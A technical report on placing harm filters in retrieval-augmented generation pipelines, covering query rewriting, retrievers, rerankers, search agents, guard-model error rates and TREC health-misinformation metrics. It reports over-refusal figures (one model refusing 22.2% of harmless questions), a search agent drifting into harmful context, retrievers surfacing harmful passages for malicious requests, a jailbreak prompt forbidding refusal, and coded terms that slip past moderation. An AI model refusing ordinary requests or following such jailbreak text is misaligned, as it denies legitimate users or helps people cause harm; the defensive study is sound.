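# Where in a retrieval pipeline harm filtering should sit

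## The stages of a retrieval pipeline and what a filter sees at each

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from a search before it answers a question. The documents may come from the open web, a company's files or a set of clinical guidelines. Developers build RAG systems because a model's own knowledge is limited to its training data, and because readers can check an answer against its sources. A RAG system runs several programs in sequence, and an operator can put a filter at any of them to keep harmful material out of the answers. The filter's position matters because each program handles different text, and a filter can judge only the text that reaches it.

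### From question to answer

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* includes the test question "Should I apply ice to a burn?" TREC is a long-running evaluation of search systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research groups in this track searched a crawl of more than a billion English web pages. The organisers class ice as unhelpful for burns, though many people use it.

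In a RAG system, the query rewriter first turns the question into one or more search queries. The track supplies a short form, "put ice on a burn", and a rewriter might produce something similar. Rewriting can also change the content. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants in that city. So the query can add words to the user's question or leave some out.

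The retriever takes the query and picks perhaps a hundred candidates from the whole index. Some retrievers score documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words extra weight; BM25 is the standard formula of this kind. Others compare embeddings, which are vectors that place related texts close together. The system computes and stores the document vectors in advance, so it encodes only the query at request time. This makes the retriever fast, but it also means no model processes the query and a document together.

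The reranker takes the query and one candidate as a single input and returns a relevance score, then repeats this for the next candidate and sorts the results. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026) reports that reranking 20 documents takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, while the retriever takes about 15 milliseconds per million. Reranking a billion pages one batch after another would therefore take a month or more for a single question. For this reason, the reranker usually gets only the retriever's top results, as in the system for UK medical guidelines described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025). A harm filter that reads the request and document together would also be too slow to run on every page.

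The next stage is context assembly. The system keeps the k highest-ranked documents (the top-k), cuts them to length, orders them and inserts them into a prompt. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) gives three to five passages as a typical number. The prompt also contains the user's question and an instruction, such as to answer only from the documents. The generator, a language model, reads the prompt and writes the answer.

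*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) states the sequence compactly, leaving out the optional reranker:

$$Q^* = M_W(q), \qquad D = M_T(Q^*), \qquad a = M_R(q \circ D)$$

The rewriter $M_W$ turns the request $q$ into a set of queries $Q^*$, the retriever $M_T$ uses those queries to fetch documents $D$, and the generator $M_R$ produces the answer $a$ from $q$ joined to $D$. The retriever does not receive $q$, so a filter in the middle of the pipeline has the rewritten queries but not the user's own words, unless the designer passes them along separately.

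### Search agents

The pipeline above searches once and then writes. A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, writes its own queries and often searches several times. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a policy that uses everything gathered so far to choose whether to search, reason, use another tool, or stop and answer. The agent adds each search result to its working memory, so each result affects the next choice.

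*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop step by step. At each step, the model has in its context the instructions, the request, and all its earlier reasoning, queries and retrieved passages. It produces either more reasoning with a new query or the final answer. A run with $T$ outputs therefore contains $T-1$ searches, and $T=1$ means the agent answered without searching. The experiments allow up to three searches with three documents each.

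In a fixed pipeline the query depends only on the request and whatever the system has stored about the user, while an agent's second query also depends on what the first search returned. A page that the filter misses in the first round can therefore influence the second query. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kidnap someone in New York. An agent might search for "kidnapping cases in New York 2024", intending to explain the legal consequences, and then fill its context with accounts of how real kidnappers worked. A filter that checked only the query would probably let it through.

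### Three problems under one name

Researchers use "harmful" for different situations. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), which found that retrieval can make models less safe, treats the threat as a user who directly asks for dangerous help. The documents may be accurate, and that is part of the danger, since wrong instructions for making a weapon are less useful to someone who wants one.

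The TREC track concerns users who mean no harm but come across dangerous false information. Its harmful documents are useful to the search topic but incorrect, and they encourage an unhelpful treatment or discourage a helpful one. The scoring treats the most credible-looking ones as the worst. Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, in *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, adopt the same definition and point out that harmful results are then a subset of the relevant ones. A filter that removes off-topic pages therefore doesn't remove them.

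Attackers can also plant documents by inserting text into the collection, or into a web page the system is likely to fetch, to corrupt the answer or give the model hidden instructions. This is a security problem with its own large literature. This report is mainly about dangerous help and dangerous falsehoods, and it covers planted documents only where research on them bears on either.

A filter for one problem may be useless for another. A classifier trained to detect weapons and crime is unlikely to stop a calm, well-written page that wrongly recommends putting ice on burns, and a fact-checker would pass a correct recipe for a nerve agent.

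### What reaches the filter

Many filters are guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a request, a document or an answer as safe or unsafe. They are usually smaller language models, and Meta's Llama Guard series appears most often in this research. A guard model's training data limit where it works well. An and colleagues note that Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on model responses and is less accurate on documents, so they added a second model and counted a document as unsafe only if both models labeled it unsafe.

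Even a perfect classifier could not judge reliably without the relevant text. A dual-use document, for example, has legitimate uses but could also help someone do harm. An and colleagues found such a case in their outputs, where a model turned a page about how police monitor vehicles with GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. The same page would be relevant to a law student asking how the police use trackers and to a driver asking how to escape a police chase with GPS.

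| Where the filter sits | What it can read | What it can do about the tracker page |
|---|---|---|
| Query stage | The request and the rewritten queries, no documents | Stop the driver, if the driver's words show the plan |
| Index, before any request | The document alone | Keep or delete the page for everyone |
| Retriever, at request time | The query and document as separate vectors or word counts | Measure closeness of topic, which is high for both askers |
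| Reranker | The query and one document together | Keep the page for the student and drop it for the driver |
| Context assembly | The request and all the chosen documents | Also catch pages that are risky only in combination |
| Generator, after writing | The request, the documents and the finished answer | Check whether the answer explains tracking or coaches an escape |

The reranker row applies only if the rewritten query still shows the driver's purpose. If both requests are rewritten as "police GPS vehicle tracking", a filter that reads only the rewritten query and the page has the same inputs for both and must treat them alike. If the driver asks the student's question, no filter in the table can tell the two requests apart by their text. The driver then gets the same answer as the student, which at least isn't written as an escape plan.

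*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested how Llama Guard 3's results change with the text it is given, using 1,405 real web pages matched to 320 harmful requests. Given the page alone, the guard flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful act and 18.8% of those that argued against it. Given the harmful request together with the page, it flagged 86.1% of pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When the researchers kept the pages but replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise, the rate fell to 35.0%.

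Nawal and colleagues conclude that the guard was responding more to the request than to the page, and their results support this. It is less clear that 35.0% is a failure, because some of these pages are safety warnings, and a person who wants a summary of one should get it. The result does show that a guard model without the asker's purpose relies on the page, which often isn't enough to decide. The requests also came from a benchmark of openly harmful behaviours, so a guard that read only the request might have done nearly as well as the one that read both.

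For falsehoods, the evidence of harm is in the document instead of the query. The burn question is unobjectionable, so a query filter has no reason to refuse it, although it might estimate that the topic attracts bad advice. The page that recommends ice is wrong whoever reads it, so in principle a check on the document alone can catch it before anyone asks a question.

### Measures

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags. Suppose an index holds 10,000 documents, 100 of them harmful, and a filter flags 80 of the harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate is only 5%, but 86% of the documents it flags are harmless because the index holds far more harmless documents than harmful ones.

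The harmful rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe. If a system receives 200 harmful requests and gives 30 unsafe answers, its harmful rate is 15%. The judge is nearly always another language model. Zhan and colleagues use GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to label answers safe or unsafe. An and colleagues use Llama Guard 2. Nawal and colleagues have GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and count 3 or more as a successful attack. They also compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 400 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.74 between GPT-4o and a human and 0.79 between the two humans, so GPT-4o agreed with a person almost as well as a second person did. Because each study sets its own threshold for an unsafe answer, a harmful rate of 15% in one paper and 10% in another may differ only because the judges differ, and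 only comparisons under the same judge are very informative.

A system can reach a harmful rate of zero by refusing everything. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, guards against this. A system that refuses 20 of 400 legitimate requests has an over-refusal rate of 5%. An and colleagues put 445 harmless questions to eleven models with retrieved documents. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of the questions, and no other model refused more than 4.7%. Gemma had looked like one of the safest models in their tests, which they attribute partly to its poor ability to extract answers from documents. Zhan and colleagues add a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, averaged over the safe answers only. A response that offers lawful alternatives scores higher than a bare refusal. Two systems with different harmful rates have different sets of safe answers, so their average helpfulness scores do not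 cover the same requests.

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search returns. Suppose a collection has five relevant pages on ice and burns, of which A, B and C are correct and X and Y are wrong. A search returns X, A, B and Y, so recall is 0.80. If a filter then deletes X, the more credible-looking of the two wrong pages, recall falls to 0.60, and by this measure the filter has made the search worse. Counting only the correct pages as relevant would avoid this drop, but recall would then be the same whether or not the search returned X.

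TREC's answer is to score each ranking twice. Compatibility with harmful expresses how closely a ranking resembles one that puts the most harmful documents first, and compatibility with helpful does the same for the most helpful. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) gives the formula, known as rank-biased overlap. Write $s_d$ for the number of documents that appear in the top $d$ of both the actual ranking and the ideal one. The score is then

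$$(1-p)\left(s_1 + p\,\frac{s_2}{2} + p^2\,\frac{s_3}{3} + p^3\,\frac{s_4}{4} + \cdots\right)$$

Each term is the fraction of the top $d$ results that the two lists share, and deeper positions get less weight. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, represents the searcher's patience. With $p = 0.8$, most of the weight is on the first few results. If the harmful ideal is X, Y and the ranking is X, A, B, Y, the shared fraction is 1/1 at depth one, 1/2 at depth two, 1/3 at depth three, 2/4 at depth four, and $2/d$ at every greater depth. The weighted sum is 0.48. The highest possible score is 0.60 because the collection has only two harmful pages.

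| Pages returned, in order | Recall | Compatibility with helpful | Compatibility with harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A, B, Y | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| A, B, Y (filter deletes X) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| B, Y (filter deletes X and A) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the filter has made one false positive by removing A, which moves Y from third place to second. This raises the harmful score from 0.12 to 0.20, even though no harmful page has come back.

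Scores on real collections are averages over many questions. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, ranks systems by their helpful score minus their harmful score. The best system that year had a helpful score of 0.350 and a harmful score of 0.089.

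## Whether ranking by relevance favours harmful material

A filter placed after the retriever or the reranker sees only the documents that a relevance ranking has chosen. If relevance rankings tend to put harmful documents near the top, a larger share of the documents reaching the filter will be harmful than in the collection as a whole. The evidence differs for malicious requests, ordinary health questions and live search engines.

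### What a relevance score leaves out

Search engineers justify sorting by relevance with the probability ranking principle, which C. J. van Rijsbergen states in the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*. Under this principle, a system should list documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance to the user. If it estimates those probabilities as accurately as its data allow, no other order based on the same data will serve the user better.

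The proof weighs two kinds of mistake. Write $P$ for the probability that a document is relevant, $c_n$ for the cost of showing a non-relevant document and $c_m$ for the cost of missing a relevant one. Showing the document has an expected cost of $c_n(1-P)$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $c_m P$. The system should therefore show it when

$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{c_n}{c_m}$$

A searcher who must not miss anything has a high $c_m$ and gets a longer list. The costs change the cut-off but not the order, because the left-hand side depends only on $P$.

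This derivation has only relevant and non-relevant documents. A page that recommends ice for burns is relevant, so showing it costs nothing. A small extension brings harm in. Let $m$ be the probability that a document is harmful, given that it is relevant, and suppose that a relevant harmless document is worth 1 to the reader while a relevant harmful one costs $h$. The expected value of showing the document, leaving aside the cost of non-relevant ones, is

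$$V = P\,[(1-m) - hm]$$

If $h = 2$, a page with $P = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$ has a value of −0.45, and a page with $P = 0.6$ and $m = 0.05$ has a value of 0.51. Ranking by relevance puts the first page on top, although the reader would be better off never seeing it. Ranking by relevance and ranking by value are sure to give the same order only if $m$ is the same for every document and low enough to keep $V$ positive.

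A relevance score does not measure how harmful a document is, so it does not inherently favour harmful documents. They rank highly when they happen to be among the best matches for the query, which depends on the collection and the question.

People who label documents often judge relevance too narrowly to exclude harmful pages, though one could argue that a page which injures its reader isn't relevant in any useful sense. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, speaks of "relevance or usefulness", which fits that broader reading. Assessors in the 2021 TREC health track rated a page's usefulness without consulting the correct medical answer, so a page wrongly recommending ice could get the highest rating. Clarke and colleagues' preference order for the track placed incorrect pages below pages with nothing useful in them, so the same page could rank at the bottom of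 that order.

Robertson accepts the principle only under certain assumptions, and thinks the main difficulty is that it treats each document separately. This matters for harm too, because a page with bad advice is less dangerous when a correction appears beside it. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, concluded that the only general solution would be to explore how every possible ranking affects the user. Ten documents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so practical systems use approximations, nearly all of which score documents one at a time.

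### Malicious requests

For someone who wants to build a bomb, the most relevant document is a good set of instructions. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested how well retrievers find harmful documents. They took 520 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions for testing language models, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model, write a text fulfilling each one. They used Llama Guard 3 to verify that the texts were harmful. They cut the texts into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and mixed these with passages from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia.

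Six retrievers searched the mixture. DPR and Contriever are older, smaller models, and the other four are built on large language models. For comparison, the researchers ran two sets of harmless factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, on the same collection.

| Retriever | Matching harmful passage first | Any harmful passage first | Correct passage first, Natural Questions | Correct passage first, TriviaQA |
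|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 43.08% | 44.52% | 53.12% |
| Contriever | 50.19% | 90.77% | 40.58% | 53.09% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 99.04% | 50.91% | 66.62% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 97.50% | 59.61% | 72.29% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 99.42% | 50.22% | 66.83% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 93.85% | 62.66% | 74.65% |

LLM2Vec ranked a passage written for the request first in 61.35% of cases and had one in its top five in 81.92%. The much higher figures for any harmful passage probably come from near-duplicates. Twenty-four of the requests concern bombs, for example, so a retriever can miss the text written for one and return the text written for another. This would also explain BGE-en-icl's results on the 32 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, a category that includes bombs. It ranked a matching passage first for only 25% of them but had one in the top five for 78%. A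 filter later in the pipeline has to deal with any harmful passage, whether or not it matches the request, and five of the six retrievers ranked a harmful passage first for over 90% of requests.

BehnamGhader and colleagues describe performance on harmless and malicious queries as strongly correlated. The correlation is positive, but six models are weak evidence that it is strong. The scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.48 between the malicious scores in the first column and the Natural Questions scores, and about 0.66 with TriviaQA. Without DPR, both fall below 0.4. DPR is unusual because it beats Contriever on Natural Questions but finds the matching harmful passage less than a third as often. Many AdvBench requests are commands, such as to write a tutorial, which DPR may handle worse than questions.

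This complicates the use of the test as a safety score. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) uses it that way, counting lower accuracy on the malicious queries as safer behaviour. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) points out that a poor retriever may miss the unsafe document and so make the whole system look safer than it is. It avoids this problem by giving the documents directly to the generator. If lower accuracy counts as safer, DPR is the safest of the six retrievers, and a retriever that returned passages at random would be rated safer still.

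Two of the retrievers, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, are built on a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1. They put a harmful passage first for 99.04% and 99.42% of requests, the two highest rates in the table. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that the safety training transfers poorly to retrieval. A plausible reason is that a chat model can write a refusal, but a retriever always returns the nearest passages, so it avoids harmful ones only if training has moved them away from the requests they answer. The experiment didn't include a matching retriever built on a Llama model without safety training, so it can't show whether the training had a small effect or none.

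A further test used more specific requests. For each of 50 AdvBench queries, a language model wrote ten different passages and then a detailed query describing each passage. A query about shoplifting, for instance, might ask for a guide that covers blending in with other customers. Promptriever ranked the intended passage at 2.09 on average, on a scale where 0 is the best match and 100 the worst. This was an easy test because the model wrote each query from the passage it was supposed to find. Still, it shows that a retriever that follows instructions can pick one harmful passage out of several on the same topic.

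In a last experiment, three language models answered the AdvBench requests with up to ten passages retrieved by NV-Embed in their prompts. The passages made all three models' answers more harmful. Llama Guard flagged 67.12% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers when the prompt contained ten passages. The prompt also included instructions to fulfil every request and not to use phrases of refusal, so this figure reflects a jailbreak as well as the retrieved text.

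The collection made retrieval easy. The machine-written texts have a title and up to four steps, and some repeat the request almost word for word. The text for the entry "Anonymous Cyberbullying App", for example, uses the entry's name as its title. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may be biased towards machine-written passages. A more serious limit is that the harmful passages were almost the only good matches available. Instructions for a bomb, for example, seldom competed with an equally relevant page about how police detect bomb-making. The results therefore can't show whether retrievers rank harmful documents above harmless ones of equal relevance.

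An and colleagues classed 94.7% of the document sets they retrieved from Wikipedia as safe, which fits a collection with few instructions for crimes. But Wikipedia isn't entirely harmless. The full version of *RAG-Safety-Bench* has 987 harmful questions, each written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be answerable from a Wikipedia document. Some of the Wikipedia passages that BehnamGhader and colleagues treated as benign might therefore help someone with bad intentions.

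When a request is malicious, relevance ranking systematically puts harmful material at the top if the collection contains it. This is almost implied by the meaning of relevance, and a better retriever will usually make the problem worse. It is not a bias towards harm, because the same retrievers return harmless Wikipedia passages for harmless questions.

### Health questions with wrong answers in the collection

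A person who asks whether to put ice on a burn wants the correct answer, but pages with incorrect answers are also relevant, so ranking by relevance could favour either kind. The TREC health tracks tested which kind it favours, using real web pages and human assessors.

The scores below are for BM25 and for mt5, a language model that the University of Waterloo's h2oloo group used to rerank BM25's results by relevance. Neither is designed to tell correct pages from incorrect ones. The 2020 figures come from NIST's *Results* page for that year, when the collection held only news sites.

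| Year and collection | Ranker | Query | Compatibility with helpful | Compatibility with harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, news | BM25 | Short | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| 2020, news | BM25 | Long | 0.366 | 0.125 |
| 2021, web | BM25 | Short | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| 2021, web | BM25 | Long | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| 2021, web | mt5 | Long | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| 2022, web | BM25 | Short | 0.169 | 0.140 |
| 2022, web | BM25 | Long | 0.199 | 0.149 |
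| 2022, web | mt5 | Long | 0.276 | 0.194 |

The balance of helpful and harmful results depends partly on the collection. On news sites, plain BM25 had a helpful score three to four and a half times its harmful score. On the open web in 2021, the two scores were about equal. The topics also changed from year to year, so the collection may not account for the whole difference.

Better relevance ranking raised both the harmful and the helpful scores. Compared with BM25 on the long query, mt5 increased the harmful score by about 25% in 2021 and 30% in 2022, and the helpful score by 50% and 39%. A searcher who switched from BM25 to mt5 would see both kinds of page more prominently, with the larger increase for helpful pages.

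The two compatibility scores are hard to compare because each measures the ranking against a different ideal list, and the lists differ in length. A harmful score of 0.144 beside a helpful score of 0.122 doesn't mean that the search returned more harmful pages than helpful ones. Counts are easier to interpret. In NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* for 2022, useful and correct pages filled 37.6% of BM25's top ten places, and incorrect pages filled 19.7%. For the mt5 reranker, the figures were 58.0% and 21.6%. The reranker mostly replaced neutral, useless or unjudged pages with correct ones. Among pages that were either correct or incorrect, the incorrect share fell from 34% to 27%.

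That result counts against the idea that relevance models prefer misinformation, but it doesn't make mt5 harmless. The number of incorrect pages in the top ten rose by only a tenth, while the harmful score, which gives the top places more weight, rose by 30%. So the reranker probably also moved incorrect pages higher within the top ten, where readers are more likely to see them.

Other relevance rerankers did less damage. The Webis group's 2021 run with a standard T5 reranker had the same harmful score as its BM25 run, 0.145, and a slightly better helpful score. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, scored each part of their system separately. Their best difference between helpful and harmful scores, 0.053, came from monoBERT, a reranker trained only on relevance, compared with 0.043 for the best fully automatic entry in the official results.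 Zhang and colleagues still suggested reranking only the top tenth of the 10,000 documents their system retrieved per question, so that harmful pages from the bottom of the list would have less chance of reaching the top.

The wording of the question may matter more than the choice of reranker. The Waterloo group also entered 2021 runs for which people first rewrote the questions to agree with the correct answer. One of these, mt5_r, appears to be the plain relevance reranker with rewritten questions. It had a helpful score of 0.267 and a harmful score of 0.093. For 2022, Clarke and colleagues list a similar pair of automatic runs. The run labelled "ref" had a helpful score of 0.331 and a harmful score of 0.126, while "ref_neg" scored 0.218 and 0.270. The label and results of "ref_neg" suggest that the group had rewritten the questions towards the opposite answer. If so, a relevance model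 tends to return pages that share the question's assumption. Someone who believes in a false cure and words the question as if it works would then get more harmful results than someone who asks neutrally.

These averages cover only questions with known harmful pages. The organisers left out three of the 35 assessed questions in 2021 and eight of the 45 in 2022 because assessors had found no harmful documents for them, and including them would lower the average harmful score. Other collections could be much worse. Carrera and colleagues report that many TREC questions have fewer than 20 known harmful documents, but that over half of the relevant documents in a 2016 collection from CLEF, a European evaluation campaign, count as harmful. Their definition for the CLEF collection is broader, covering any relevant page with a trustworthiness score below 20 out of 100. Even so, a ranker that drew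 evenly from the relevant pages in such a collection would fill more than half of its results with untrustworthy ones.

Relevance ranking often exposes readers to more harmful pages than a weaker search would, because it finds more pages of every kind on the topic. But for neutral health questions, it is too strong to say that relevance ranking systematically favours harmful material, since in the 2022 counts it favoured correct pages over incorrect ones.

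### Live search engines

Commercial search engines rank pages by popularity, authority and the searcher's location as well as relevance, and they apply their own moderation rules. A study of their results therefore measures the combined effect of these factors, which also shape the results a RAG system gets when it queries a web search engine.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commissioned such a study from the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), a US research group, which Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues report in *One Click Away*. In March 2023, they ran web, image and video searches for 30 terms about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL. They collected up to 100 links per search, 37,647 in total. Two people classified each page, and others settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 69% of the pages, so the study's percentages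 are approximate.

| Type of page | Top five results | All results |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes self-injury | 22% | 22% |
| Ambiguous | 27% | 23% |
| Aims at prevention | 28% | 22% |
| Unrelated | 23% | 33% |

"Promotes" covers pages that celebrate, glorify or encourage the behaviour or give instructions for it. Such pages made up 19% of results in first position and 22% of the top five. Ofcom's *Search engines can act as one-click gateways to self-harm and suicide content* (2024) presents this rise as a sign of how prevalent the material is. One harmful link in five is plainly too many for a searcher in distress, but the figures suggest that ranking by relevance does not favour harmful material. The share was slightly lower in first position than in the rest, and the same in the top five as in the whole list.

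Unrelated pages make the full list look less harmful than it is. Among related pages, 29% of those in the top five promoted self-injury, compared with 33% across the full list. The engines ranked prevention pages higher, but not harmful ones. On Google's web search, only 7% of first results (about two of 30) promoted self-injury, compared with 20% of top-five results. Ranking did not systematically put harmful material first, at least for these terms in early 2023.

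The researchers deliberately included terms that self-harm communities use, and they didn't use the engines' safe-search settings, so the 22% figure isn't a rate for typical searches on these subjects either. Image search had the highest share of harmful results, at 28%, compared with 20% for web pages and 16% for videos. Ofcom's summary overstates the share for images by giving 50% as the "proportion of harmful or extreme results". In the underlying report, 50% is the proportion of all the harmful links found that were images.

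### Data voids

The wording of the search made a larger difference than the position of the result. Some online communities write about self-injury in altered spellings and abbreviations to escape moderation. Jussim and colleagues give the made-up example of a community that has to hide its interest in dancing, so it writes "d@nse". They report that people are six times as likely to meet harmful content when they search with the terms these self-injury communities use.

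The multiplier appears to come from two shares of the whole sample. Harmful pages found with cryptic terms made up 19% of all results, and harmful pages found with ordinary terms made up 3%. Dividing 19 by 3 gives a ratio of risks only if both kinds of term produced equal numbers of results, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If 20 of the 30 terms had been cryptic, with the same number of links for each term, the same shares would imply that cryptic terms carried about three times the risk of ordinary ones.

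Ofcom and the NCRI link the effect to data voids, which are search terms for which little reliable or safe information exists. A charity that helps people stop self-harming will write "self-harm" on its pages but may never use a community's code word for it. When someone searches for the code word, most of the matching pages come from the community that invented it. The ranker follows the probability ranking principle and puts the best matches first, even though they are harmful. BehnamGhader and colleagues created much the same situation by mixing harmful instructions into an encyclopedia.

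Jussim and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the engines' moderation recognises ordinary words but misses disguised ones. Both explanations predict more harmful results for cryptic terms, and the study's data can't show which one applies. If moderation has merely missed a disguised word, a filter that recognises the word can remove the harmful pages and let safer ones move up. In a true data void there are few safer pages, so the same filter would leave the searcher with unrelated results or none.

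## Filtering at the query stage

A query filter acts before the system fetches anything. It has only a few words to process, and blocking a search keeps any dangerous pages it would have returned out of the generator's prompt. Zhan and colleagues give some reason to expect this to help. They grouped search agents' answers to harmful requests by the queries the agents had sent. On two of three test sets, harmful answers were least common when the agent had not searched and most common when at least one of its queries was unsafe. On the third set, which consisted of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), the pattern weakened or partly reversed because most answers were harmful with or without a search.

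The link between unsafe queries and unsafe answers is only a correlation. A model that tends to write unsafe queries probably also tends to write unsafe answers, so blocking a query may not change the answer. An operator can block the search, predict whether its results will be harmful, rewrite the query, or retrain the model that writes it. Only retraining also changes the model's tendency to write unsafe text.

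### Blocking the search

The simplest query filter runs a guard model on the request or the query, and refuses or skips the search when the label is unsafe. The operator then has to choose between missed harm and false alarms. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, ran twelve existing guard models on six benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Five of them show the range:

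| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 80.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37.1% | 7.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 20.4% |

None of the twelve kept both error rates below 10%. Some of the benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the false-positive rate on everyday questions should be lower. But some people have good reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions. A parent who finds an unfamiliar term for self-harm in a child's messages will search for that term, just as the child would. Toxicologists and content moderators routinely face the same problem. Blocking the query denies the parent every result, including prevention pages, whereas a filter later in the pipeline could remove the harmful pages and keep the rest.

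Coded vocabulary causes the opposite error, since a guard model will probably miss a disguised word it has never encountered. Blocking also leaves the generator unchanged, which may be why Zhan and colleagues found that it reduced harm only marginally.

### Predicting harmful results

The query "put ice on a burn" would not trigger a guard model, but the search may return bad advice. Carrera and colleagues investigate whether a system can estimate this risk from the query alone, a task they call Query Harmfulness Prediction. The task adapts query performance prediction, an established technique for estimating how well a search will go, to predict the ranking's compatibility with harmful results.

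The classical predictors use word statistics. If a collection has $N$ documents and $N_t$ of them contain the term $t$, the term's inverse document frequency (IDF) is $\log(N/N_t)$, which is high for rare terms. A related score, collection query similarity (SCQ), also uses $f_t$, the number of times the term occurs in the whole collection:

$$\mathrm{SCQ}(t) = (1+\log f_t)\,\log\frac{N}{N_t}$$

SCQ is highest for terms that occur many times in few documents. The predictor for a query is the average or maximum SCQ of its terms. It doesn't measure whether a page is true, but it might still work for harm filtering, because a query that finds relevant pages easily may also find the harmful ones among them.

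The newer predictors come from GPT-4o, which rated each query from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, polarisation, potential misinformation, conflicting information and overall controversy. Carrera and colleagues expected uncontroversial topics to attract few harmful pages, and topics such as unconventional treatments to attract many.

They tested both kinds on the TREC health questions from 2021 and 2022 and on the CLEF collection from 2016. The table gives correlations between selected predictors and the harmful scores of two rankers, BM25 and MiniLM. MiniLM is a neural reranker that reorders BM25's top 100.

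| Predictor | TREC 2021, BM25 | TREC 2021, MiniLM | TREC 2022, BM25 | TREC 2022, MiniLM | CLEF 2016, BM25 | CLEF 2016, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IDF | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.136 |
| Maximum SCQ | 0.182 | 0.108 | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.369 | 0.286 |
| Controversy | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.215 | 0.308 | 0.245 |
| Ambiguity | 0.269 | 0.244 | 0.445 | 0.312 | 0.265 | 0.211 |
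| Conflicting information | 0.369 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.198 |

The language model's ratings predicted harm better than word statistics did on both TREC collections. Maximum SCQ did best on CLEF, where over half of the relevant documents count as harmful, so predicting relevance is nearly the same as predicting harm.

All of these correlations are modest. The highest, 0.445 for ambiguity, means that the rating accounts for about 20% of the variation in harmful scores between questions. It is also the best result from thirteen predictors. The 2022 track scored only 37 questions for harm, so this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.67. For MiniLM, the same rating reached only 0.312, which was not statistically significant. Carrera and colleagues note that neural rankers are also hard to predict on ordinary measures of search quality, which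 is a practical drawback because many RAG systems use a neural reranker.

They find it encouraging that the predictions varied less for queries with very harmful results than for queries with few harmful results. But a filter also has to let harmless queries through, and the predictions for those were widely scattered, so any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous queries would probably flag many harmless ones too.

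Carrera and colleagues propose using the predictions to warn users, suggest another wording or send risky queries to a search system with stricter filters. These responses do little harm when the prediction is wrong. Refusing to search would do much more, and correlations this low don't justify it.

### Rewriting the query

A rewriter lets the search run but changes the query. How much this could achieve depends on how strongly wording affects results, and on some platforms the effect is very large. Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, had 30 new TikTok accounts search for breast-cancer videos in May 2026. The language model GPT-5.4-nano labelled a screenshot of each video for misinformation.

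| Wording of the query | Before diagnosis | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical ("core needle biopsy breast") | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' stories ("breast cancer not alone") | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine ("breast swelling herbal remedies") | 54.1% | 53.5% |

The low rates for patients' stories suggest that lay language isn't the cause. The alternative-medicine group also contained queries that expressed distrust of doctors without naming a remedy, such as "avoid biopsy breast lump". Still, someone who asks for herbal remedies wants different videos from someone who asks about a biopsy, so a rewriter couldn't reduce the rate eightfold without changing the question.

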